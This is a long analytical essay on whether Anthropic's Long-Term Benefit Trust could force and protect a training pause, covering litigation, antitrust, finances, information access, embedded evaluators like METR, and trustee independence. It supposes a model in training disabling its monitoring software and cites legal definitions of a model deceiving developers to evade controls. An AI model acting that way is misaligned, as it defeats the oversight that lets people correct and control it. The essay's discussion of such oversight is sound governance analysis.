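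Opponents could also try to weaken the Trust without ending it. The trustees' majority on the board depends on a single seat, so reducing their seats from four to three would let the other four directors outvote the Trust's three. This change would seem modest, and some employees who would never vote to abolish the Trust might accept it.

The prospect of an override could discourage the trustees from forcing a pause, even if the override would come too late to end it. Suppose the trustees forced a three-week halt, the engineers fixed the problem, and training resumed before the co-founders had gathered enough votes. The co-founders could still continue the campaign and remove the Trust's power for the future. Trustees who expected this might save their power for a greater danger, and they would have to judge whether the current one was great enough to justify using it.

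## Protecting a pause from lawsuits and financial pressure

If Anthropic's managers choose to pause, outside investors cannot vote them down, because the co-founders control the general vote. Investors can still sue the directors or sell their shares. Lawsuits are probably a smaller threat than financial pressure, since Delaware law gives directors wide discretion to pause for safety reasons. Falling sales or the loss of many staff, however, might change the managers' minds. The trustees, who had been protecting the managers' decision to pause, would then have to force them to continue it.

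### What an unhappy stockholder would have to prove

Directors of an ordinary company would be more exposed to lawsuits over a pause. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defense that Craigslist's two controlling owners had adopted to keep running the classified-ads site largely as a community service. The court reasoned that directors of a for-profit company could not openly give up on increasing its value for stockholders. Delaware created the public benefit corporation three years later.

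Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of such companies to balance profit with the company's other aims, but does not rank those aims. A stockholder who lost money in a pause therefore must show more than that it was expensive. The directors are protected unless they were uninformed, had a conflict of interest, or made a choice that no sensible person would approve.

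Directors who had read the test results and heard what a pause would cost should easily pass a court's review, though a director with a large stake in a rival AI company might have a conflict of interest.

The directors could also defend a pause as good for stockholders, since avoiding a loss that insurers might not cover is an ordinary business reason to wait. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

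Section 365 refers only to directors' decisions, so this protection would not cover a pause that Dario Amodei ordered as chief executive, because he would be acting as an officer. Delaware courts would probably defer to him anyway, as they usually do on business decisions, but the board could remove the doubt by reviewing the evidence and voting to approve the pause. The Trust's directors could propose that vote, which would pass easily while management supported the pause.

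Even directors who lost such a case would be unlikely to pay damages. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a director who strikes the wrong balance but has no conflict of interest has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Investors might instead ask a judge to order the company to restart training, but the judge would be very reluctant to take over that decision.

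### The listing made it easier to sue

Under Section 367, shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing lowered the minimum stake investors need to sue. Before the listing, they needed two percent of the company, which is roughly 350 million shares, worth about $29 billion at the $83 offering price. Now a group of investors can sue if together they hold about $2 million in shares, which is about 24,100 shares at that price and fewer if the price rises. The minimum doesn't depend on voting rights, so Amazon and Google could sue over a pause even though they have no general vote.

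Other rules still screen out many suits. Stockholders who claim that directors ran a company badly usually have to sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. They must have owned stock when the events took place, so an activist could not buy shares after a pause began and then challenge the decision to start it. Before suing, they must also ask the board to bring the claim itself, or show that at least half of the directors could not judge that request fairly.

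Members of the public generally cannot use these rules, because section 365 creates no duty to them. Someone a dangerous model might harm would have to buy $2 million of Anthropic stock to use them, or rely on another kind of law, such as consumer protection or liability for injuries.

The trustees could not ask a court to enforce the balancing duty either, because the Trust owns one share with no economic rights, which is far below the 2% threshold and probably has no market value. If the directors refused to pause, the trustees could still replace the ones they elect.

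Directors can strengthen their defense before a dispute begins. Section 366 requires a public benefit corporation to tell stockholders, at least every two years, which objectives and standards its board has set for the public purpose and how well the company has met them. Anthropic plans to report every year. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and expanding prosperity, so both supporters and opponents of a pause could cite it. If the board also adopted a standard for when to hold a model back, it could later show that a pause followed its own rule.

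### If the directors do not pause

Directors who examine the danger and decide to continue development have the same protection, so a stockholder who sued them for neglecting the public would probably lose.

A plaintiff would have a better chance against directors who made no effort to oversee the company. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The stockholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A similar claim against Anthropic's directors would concern their failure to oversee the company rather than how they balanced competing interests, so the $2 million minimum probably would not apply.

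Anthropic's directors have a safety and risk committee, which would make such a claim harder to prove. But the company has published detailed warnings about its technology. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) notes the company's concern that these statements "may be used against us in litigation." A plaintiff could cite them to show that the directors knew what to watch for.

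Suits like the one against Blue Bell usually follow a disaster, because the plaintiff has to show that the company suffered harm. The threat of a suit might make directors more careful, but it would rarely stop a training run in time.

### Who can take the trustees to court

Anthropic and sufficiently large groups of long-term stockholders can enforce the trust agreement against the trustees, but Morley and colleagues did not specify how much stock a group needs or how long it must have held it. According to Rijo's account of the exhibits, Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus, so an investor's lawyers can now read the terms.

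A holding period makes the right less useful to an activist who buys shares after a pause has lowered their price, but it doesn't hinder investors who have owned a large stake for years.

A right to enforce the Trust is also narrower than the power to override it. Plaintiffs would have to show that the trustees had departed from the Trust's purpose, and a court would not normally substitute its own judgment for the trustees'. When management supports a pause, the trustees may only need to leave their directors in place, which gives a plaintiff little to challenge. Removing a director who wanted to restart training would be riskier. Investors could then argue that the trustees had ignored profit, which is part of the Trust's purpose, so the trustees should record that they considered the financial cost.

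Anthropic is unlikely to sue over a pause its managers want. If a pause were forced on them, the chief executive might want the company to sue, but the board has authority over the company's lawsuits. Four Trust-elected directors acting together could refuse to bring the case.

Stockholders could also sue trustees for doing too little. An early investor who backed Anthropic out of concern about AI might argue that the trustees neglected their purpose by leaving a board seat empty for many months. That would be easier to prove than a claim that they should have chosen more cautious directors.

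### The antitrust suit

Companies that slow down together run a legal risk that a company stopping alone does not. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paid subscribers to those services nationwide.

Huamani (2026) describes the plaintiffs' case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, leaders at the other three companies, publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs call this an illegal deal to make AI improve more slowly than it would under competition, which they say leaves subscribers with less for their money.

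Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against such deals, applies only if companies have actually agreed to restrain competition. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege more than rivals behaving alike. The public exchange in September is more than that, but general support for slowing down doesn't settle which company will stop, what it will stop or for how long. The plaintiffs' case looks weak unless they find evidence of more specific promises. (Rivals don't need a written contract to break the law, however, and a court can infer an agreement from circumstances.)

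If the plaintiffs proved an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies could find it easier to defend a shared testing standard than a joint promise to stop training.

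Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting safety work. Companies can also ask the government to impose a slowdown on everyone. The plaintiffs do not object to that, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). US antitrust law also generally protects companies that lobby for legislation.

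Section 1 does not apply to a pause that Anthropic decides on alone, because such a pause involves no agreement. Anthropic could lose that advantage by bargaining with its rivals. Both situations in which its safety policy requires a delay depend on what competitors have done. Anthropic can read a competitor's published safety report and decide to wait, but its executives would take a much greater risk by calling the competitor and agreeing on how long both would wait. The board could reduce the risk by basing its decision on Anthropic's own models and recording its reasons.

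### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Investors who could not show that a pause was unlawful might instead claim that Anthropic had misled them about the chance of one. The rules on balancing would not protect the directors from this claim, because it would fall under federal securities law. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a seriously misleading prospectus, but they can recover damages only if the shares are worth less than the offering price. Anthropic could therefore defend a pause partly by pointing to its warnings to investors.

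Anthropic tells buyers on the cover of its prospectus that it must balance their financial interests against other people's. In an amendment on November 2, it warned that it expects it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This appears to be the doubling of progress that would bring Anthropic's models under the policy's rules on delay. Investors therefore had notice that the rules might soon apply, although the policy would still require a delay only in certain competitive conditions.

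Anthropic refused on principle to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said that he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could seriously damage its reputation however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Customers could react similarly to a pause in development, although a pause is different from a refusal to allow certain uses.

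Other parts of the prospectus would help an investor who felt misled. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads its core business plan as "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Someone who bought shares because of that plan could be surprised by a pause aimed at this kind of research.

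### Nearly $900 billion in bills

A pause would not cancel Anthropic's spending commitments. In the November 2 amendment, the company put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, with some payments due as late as 2045 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). The $895.4 billion total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

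Anthropic may be able to avoid some of this spending. *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion, about a quarter of the total, carries conditions or rights to terminate. But *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) points out that the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic pays as they deliver that capacity, so a pause would not postpone the payments, though a late data center would.

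Anthropic could afford a short pause much more easily than a long one because its payments rise after the first year. It has to pay $70.7 billion in the year after September 30, 2026, an average of about $18 billion a quarter. It expects $451.6 billion in commitments to come due before the end of 2030. If that figure includes the first year, the rest averages about $117 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, so Anthropic is relying on substantial growth. If a pause held sales near their present level for years, Anthropic could not pay its bills without large amounts of new money.

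Google can tie $30 billion of that new funding to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public copies of the contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how small a setback would delay a payment. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for chip rent, with 9% annual interest added to the debt. Anthropic would therefore need less cash during a pause, but its debt would keep growing while the chips sat idle.

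### The share price, staff and customers

A lower share price would not let outside investors replace the board, but it would make raising money by selling new stock more expensive. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience as it burns through billions of dollars. A long pause would require even more patience from them.

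Investors may already have allowed for some of the financial risk of a pause. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to value the stock less. Those who paid less because Anthropic might put safety first would have less reason to sell if it paused development.

Anthropic's shares did not crash after Amodei announced the latest training delay on November 30. Fortune reported that they fell below the offering price within a week of the listing but stood about 45% above it by December 4, and the announcement came in the middle of that rise. This is weak evidence about a longer halt, because the delay was only six weeks and many other things affect a newly listed stock.

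Employees could be harder to keep than investors. An engineer with $4 million in stock would lose $1 million on paper if the price fell by a quarter, and a rival could offer both new stock and a model to work on. Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, but this would stop few people from leaving, since those shares give them votes but no money.

Customers can keep using the models Anthropic already sells. In the year through the end of September, more than 11,900 of them each spent at least $100,000, and about 250 spent more than $10 million. Customers would have a reason to leave if competitors released something much better during the pause.

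The third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of how quickly that might happen. Anthropic's revenue growth fell to 47%, from 144% the quarter before, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to models that compared poorly with rivals'. Weaker models therefore seem to have slowed Anthropic's growth without reducing its sales. The company also paused some training for several weeks that summer, but such a pause would do most of its financial damage later, by delaying the next model.

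### What a three-month halt would interrupt

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* contrasts a pause in training with the US government's order of June 12, 2026, which suspended Anthropic's two most powerful models. The order took products away from customers, whereas a pause in building the next model leaves existing products available.

The table gives a rough estimate for three months without training new models, based on third-quarter sales and the average payments due over the following year.

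| Activity | Effect of a three-month training halt |
| --- | --- |
| Sales of existing models | Continue, at about $17 billion for the quarter before any growth |
| Payments for computing | Continue, at about $18 billion for the quarter |
| Employees' use of existing models | Continues, unless the pause covers internal use |
| The next model | Arrives at least three months late |
| Funding linked to revenue | Could arrive late if sales miss a target |

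Anthropic can afford a pause. It had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count. Its third-quarter operating costs were about $17.5 billion, so the money would have covered that level of spending for more than a year and a half even with no revenue.

The larger cost would be lost growth. If a delayed model cut growth in one quarter from 47% to 20%, sales would be about $20.3 billion instead of $24.9 billion. Losing roughly $4.5 billion in sales would be painful, but that is less than 4% of the cash Anthropic had before the listing. Sales in later quarters would also be lower if customers who had moved to a rival did not return.

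Anthropic could recover part of the loss by using idle training computers to serve customers. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that a shortage of computing capacity can limit the company's sales. Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and it might need fewer of them during a halt. The savings would depend on how much of its capacity normally goes to training and how easily it could switch those machines over.

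## What the trustees are told

Anthropic has the money to pause and its directors have the authority to order a pause, but the trustees can ask for one only if they know that something is wrong. They might find out because a rule requires Anthropic to warn them, because managers brief them, or because they ask or check for themselves. The Trust has some right or promise of each kind, but the trustees couldn't rely on any of them to learn of a dangerous model while it was still in training.

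### Advance notice

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic described "protective provisions" in the Class T stock that entitle the Trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Morley and colleagues describe these as key actions by the board. If the right covers only board actions, it leaves out many decisions about training runs, which managers can normally start, stop and restart without a board vote.

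Under the September 2026 charter that loops read, managers who expected to lose a vote on a pause would have to warn the trustees before handing a sufficiently capable model to a company that had no Trust.

Being notified of an action doesn't let the trustees block it. They had five days' warning before a large transfer of voting stock, which is enough time to call their directors and ask for a board meeting, but not to fill an empty seat. These notice rules also predate the listing. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus describes the Trust's power over directors and doesn't mention notice, though a summary that short would probably leave it out anyway.

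### The right to ask

Under a separate agreement, the trustees can request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for certain reasons, which Morley and colleagues say include protecting customers' confidential information and avoiding clearly unreasonable effort that far exceeds the benefit to the Trust. Neither reason would let managers withhold test results that were merely embarrassing. Managers might object to a request for every log from a training run, so the trustees would do better to ask for particular results.

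If Anthropic refused anyway, the trustees could use Delaware law, which lets any stockholder inspect certain company records for a purpose related to its interest as a stockholder. The Trust is a stockholder even though its one share earns nothing, and deciding whether to remove a director should count as such a purpose. The company has five business days to answer before the stockholder can go to court. But since 2025, the law has mostly limited inspections to formal documents, such as board minutes and the materials directors received. The trustees could learn from these what managers had told the board about a model, but probably not what the engineers had seen.

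Asking a Trust-elected director would be quicker, because directors have much broader access to company records. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery explained that when a director serves as a stockholder's representative, the stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. Anthropic could argue that the directors the Trust elects do not represent it in this sense, because they owe it no special loyalty. A cautious director might want the board's permission before sharing details of an unreleased model.

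The trustees could learn of failures that nobody has mentioned to them by making a standing request, such as one for a monthly list of every incident in which a model in training got around a safeguard. This would give them something close to a right to be told. The agreement, as Morley and colleagues describe it, seems broad enough to allow such a request.

### Briefings and Risk Reports

Anthropic has promised the Trust regular briefings since April 2026, when it published version 3.2 of its safety policy. How useful the briefings are for a pause depends on how often they happen. Anthropic halted training for several weeks that summer, so a monthly briefing might have reached the trustees before training resumed, but a quarterly one could easily have come too late.

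Managers also decide what to emphasize in a briefing. The company's August 2026 Risk Report shows how much this can matter, because an outside evaluator read a private version that differed from the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The safety policy's rules on delay can apply to a model if the pace of progress doubles, so the trustees would want to know how close the company was to that point.

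In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. The evaluator, METR, used numbers in the private report to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a trustee who read only the public version could have thought the figure was well below two.

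The trustees have a strong claim to see the private versions of Risk Reports, because they sometimes have to approve a report and can hardly do that responsibly without its most important evidence. If managers did not offer that evidence, the trustees could use their right to request information.

The trustees can also tell the public what they think of the company's conduct. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a two-page commentary from the Trust, after the company's assessment of its own progress. Trustees who had struggled to get information could complain there, and managers who expected this might be more forthcoming. But the report is annual, so the threat of public complaint would do more to improve routine briefings than to get the trustees an urgent answer.

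### Outside reviews, staff and money

A trustee who doubts a Risk Report can question the people who wrote it. Since April, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewer.

METR's earlier work for Anthropic gives an idea of what such a reviewer might see. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about AI automating research. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR used five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, so the report could still be revised during the review.

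The METR review is also useful to trustees who don't know what to ask for, because it shows that Anthropic wrote an internal review of its own report. The trustees could ask for the internal review of any later report. If the internal reviewers were more worried than the final authors, the trustees could start by asking about that disagreement.

However, this right covers Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes months apart. If a model misbehaves in training, the misbehavior may not appear in a report until long after managers have decided how to respond.

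It is less clear who helps the trustees with their daily work. In 2023, Morley and colleagues wrote that, besides its five trustees, the Trust had a Delaware trust institution that handles narrow administrative matters so that Delaware law applies. They mentioned no employees or fixed budget, only the right to request resources from the company. Anthropic has since filed the trust agreement with its prospectus, but the information agreement is a separate document.

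A budget of their own would serve the trustees better than asking Anthropic for resources. If they needed the company's approval to hire an expert on models that deceive their testers, managers would learn what the trustees were investigating and could dispute the cost. Even two full-time researchers, paid from a fund that managers did not control, could read every Risk Report closely and notice when an answer didn't match an earlier one.

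### Employees who want to raise an alarm

Engineers are most likely to see a problem first, and they have ways to report it. Under version 2.2 of the safety policy, from 2025, staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promised a way to take complaints about that officer to one or more directors.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to give employees who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger. Developers must share these reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

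Under the law and the 2025 policy, these reports go to managers and directors, not to trustees. The Trust's own directors would see the quarterly reports and could raise them with the trustees, but by then a warning might be three months old.

An engineer could call a trustee directly, at some personal risk. The California law protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues who can investigate the problem. Trustees don't clearly fit any of these categories, and an employee who discussed an unreleased model with one might be breaking a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic could remove most of this risk by telling staff in writing that they may speak to trustees about safety. That would cost the company almost nothing and make it harder for managers to control what the trustees heard.

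### Six evaluators inside the company

The biggest recent change in who has access to Anthropic's internal information came on October 15, 2026, when the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit. Anthropic reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help competitors or criminals, so it would let outsiders study that information and publish their conclusions instead.

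The METR team has six members, with company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can make them remove certain sensitive details.

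Three weeks later, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was allowed to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

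Anthropic's reason for the cuts doesn't apply to the trustees, who aren't developing a competing model. The company would have little excuse for refusing them the full assessment or a private conversation with the evaluators. If these conversations were regular, the trustees could learn about a training run from someone able to see it, without waiting for a manager to describe it.

But METR's access doesn't by itself create a link to the Trust. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to evaluators who would check that it kept its safety commitments and "report incidents." In the passage, which *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) quotes at length, he didn't specify who should receive the reports. He compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside a bank. Those examiners report to a regulator that can order the bank to change.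 METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. The company's closest equivalent to such a regulator is the trustees, who can replace most of its directors.

Gyges answers no to the question in the essay's title, arguing that METR has too few people, that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants, and that METR is too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

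The concern about independence is reasonable, but METR's record counts against the idea that it would simply protect Anthropic. In an earlier exercise, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR then announced. METR also pointed out how close the company's speedup was to two. Gyges was writing in September, before the team got its new access or published the November assessment.

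Anthropic's power to withdraw access is the more serious weakness. If managers ended METR's access during a dispute, the trustees would have good reason to suspect a problem, and the directors they elect could propose that the board restore access. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Ending all such work would break a public promise, though replacing METR with a friendlier evaluator would not obviously do so.

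Anthropic is also bringing in Accenture, a large consulting firm, as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture, which could make Accenture a friendlier evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch models during training and speak directly to employees. But there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it. The trustees could help write some, starting with a rule that evaluators tell the trustees about serious incidents.

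Even independent evaluators need more than access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the state of the science as well as the field's independence. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests. Six people with good access could still miss a problem that Anthropic's much larger staff had also missed.

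### A dangerous model in training

Suppose a model Anthropic is training begins to disable the software that monitors it. Nobody outside the company has used the model. Engineers stop the run, and managers start discussing when to resume. The table gives a plausible order in which people would learn of the incident. The times are rough guesses, except for the legal deadline.

| Who | How they would learn | When |
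| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers on the run | A monitoring alert or a strange result | Within hours or days |
| The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive | Staff tell them | Soon afterward |
| METR's team | Its own access, or a conversation with an engineer | About the same time, if it notices |
| The board's safety and risk committee | Managers or METR tell it | When someone decides to |
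| California's Office of Emergency Services | A report required by law, if the behavior is serious enough | Within 15 days of discovery |
| The trustees | A director, a briefing, METR or an employee | At the next briefing, unless someone calls them first |

California's deadline applies to "critical safety incidents." These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law doesn't require the company to get the state's permission before restarting, but a state official could learn of the deception before the trustees do, although they elect most of Anthropic's board.

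**No published rule requires managers to tell the trustees before training resumes.** The trustees' known rights to notice wouldn't apply, because Anthropic would not be transferring the model or its shares. Risk Reports mostly cover models already in use. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer inform the trustees of their formal decisions under the safety policy, but the policy might not require any decision about this run. Managers could pause training for ten days, fix what they thought was wrong, resume, and tell the trustees at the next briefing without breaking any of these rules.

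Managers may well tell the trustees sooner. A chief executive who had just stopped an expensive training run over safety might welcome their support, and Anthropic may have promised the trustees more in private than it has published. The trustees are less likely to hear from managers who don't think the behavior is dangerous. Those managers, who might be sincere, would see no reason to pause or to call anyone. The trustees would then most likely hear about it, if at all, from an engineer who disagreed or from someone at METR.

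A simple rule would close much of this gap. Anthropic could promise to tell the trustees within a day whenever it stops a major training run for safety reasons, and again before restarting it. The rule should also cover cases in which the engineers responsible for safety recommend a stop and managers refuse, because otherwise managers could avoid telling the trustees by not stopping.

### Relying on the people they oversee

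The first five trustees all had demanding jobs elsewhere, while Anthropic's managers work on its models full time. One objection is that such trustees can only supervise the company through what it tells them. Even a manager's honest summary may mislead them by leaving out one worrying estimate, especially if they have no staff to notice the omission.

The usual reply is that part-time overseers can question directors and call in outside experts. Company boards work in much the same way, since most outside directors also have other jobs. Trustees can ask why the engineers disagreed, or whether anyone has repeated a test, without knowing how to train a model. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." If so, it may be better suited to asking such questions than to judging a model's behavior directly.

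That reply works best once a dispute is public. Amodei publicly gave his reasons for the training delay he announced on November 30, so the trustees don't need a secret source to know about it. Before the company decides in January whether to extend the delay, the trustees can ask the directors what has improved and ask METR whether it agrees. If investors want training to start early, an independent finding that the security work is unfinished would be the trustees' strongest argument for waiting.

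To force a pause, the trustees would need to hear of a danger that managers had dismissed or not reported. Asking good questions would help less in that case, because the trustees wouldn't know there was a danger to ask about. They would depend on a director, an evaluator or an employee contacting them, perhaps against the managers' wishes.

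## Who the trustees are and whether they would act

A trustee who received such a warning would still have to decide whether to act on it. Acting could mean opposing the chief executive, much of the staff and some very large investors over evidence that experts dispute. How likely the trustees are to act depends partly on how they became trustees and what they could lose by acting.

### How someone becomes a trustee

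Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year of searching and interviewing. Anthropic said it had looked for people of strong character who understood AI's risks and benefits. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote. Morley and colleagues compare this to a nonprofit hospital, where the sitting directors pick the new ones.

Anthropic's managers still have some influence, because the trustees must consult the chief executive and the directors about each candidate. They must also notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, and KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on it. The trustees can appoint someone over management's objections, but they may avoid candidates management dislikes if they want a good working relationship.

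Each term lasts one year, so that the trustees regularly reassess one another. A governor of the US Federal Reserve can serve for 14 years, partly so that politicians cannot easily punish an unpopular decision. Because the other trustees decide whether to renew a trustee's term, its short length is less of a weakness than it looks, but a trustee who was alone in wanting to confront management could be gone within a year. Morley and colleagues leave unclear whether the duty to consult the chief executive also covers renewals. If it does, he can comment on every trustee every year.

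*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) cites an unnamed source who says the trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. When Anthropic appointed Ben Bernanke, it said trustees hold no equity, do not share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service. A fall in the share price therefore doesn't reduce their pay. For comparison, a 1% fall from the offering price would cost each co-founder about $200 million on paper.

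The pay could still make a trustee reluctant to risk the position. Several hundred thousand dollars is a lot of money for someone whose main job is at a charity or a university.

### Other ties to the company

The trustees own no shares, which makes them financially independent but does not show that they are independent of the managers in other ways. It matters who selected them and whether they can reach their own judgment when people they like and depend on for information disagree with them.

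Even the trustees' financial independence may be incomplete. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds shares that were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fund will donate to philanthropic organizations, and the co-founders have pledged to give away most of their own equity. A trustee who runs a charity could hope for some of that money without owning any shares, and a long pause could reduce the amount available. There is no sign that this has influenced any trustee. Anthropic could address this by barring the fund from supporting any organization that a serving trustee leads.

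This problem is harder at OpenAI, because the nonprofit foundation that controls the company also owns 26% of it, and many of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Anthropic's trustees have no such stake in the company and do not sit on its board.

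The trustees are less independent in how they were chosen. The law scholar Kevin Frazier pointed out to Stokel-Walker that the founders helped select the first trustees. He thought this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The founders' influence should fade as the original trustees leave, and only one, Neil Buddy Shah, remains. But Shah chairs the Trust and has been a trustee throughout, so someone the company chose has been involved in selecting every new trustee.

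Independent judgment is the hardest of these to check from outside. Weinberg and Pau's source said the trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. Regular contact makes them better informed but can also make them reluctant to oppose people they have been helping. Anthropic expects Bernanke, for example, to contribute to its economic research, so he would work with some of the company's staff while helping to oversee their managers.

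### The trustee who joined the company

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, oversaw Anthropic's managers as a trustee and then went to work for one of them. Anthropic (2026) announced on January 21 that he had joined the Trust. He was still a trustee on July 9, when the company announced Bernanke's appointment and listed Cuéllar among the three existing trustees.

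On August 4, Anthropic named Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer. The job covers policy, international engagement and relations with governments, according to the company news release quoted in At the Lectern's *Former Justice Cuéllar takes new corporate AI position* (2026). He gave up two posts at Stanford University to take it, including one he had started the month before, as Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026) reported. He had been a trustee for less than seven months, and Kahn confirms that he left the Trust for this job.

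Cuéllar reports to Daniela Amodei, according to a company spokesperson cited in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026). The announcement of his job came less than four weeks after the one that listed him as a trustee, so he was probably discussing the job with Anthropic while he still helped oversee the company. Nothing public suggests that this affected any decision he made, and Anthropic gained a senior executive who knows the Trust from having served on it.

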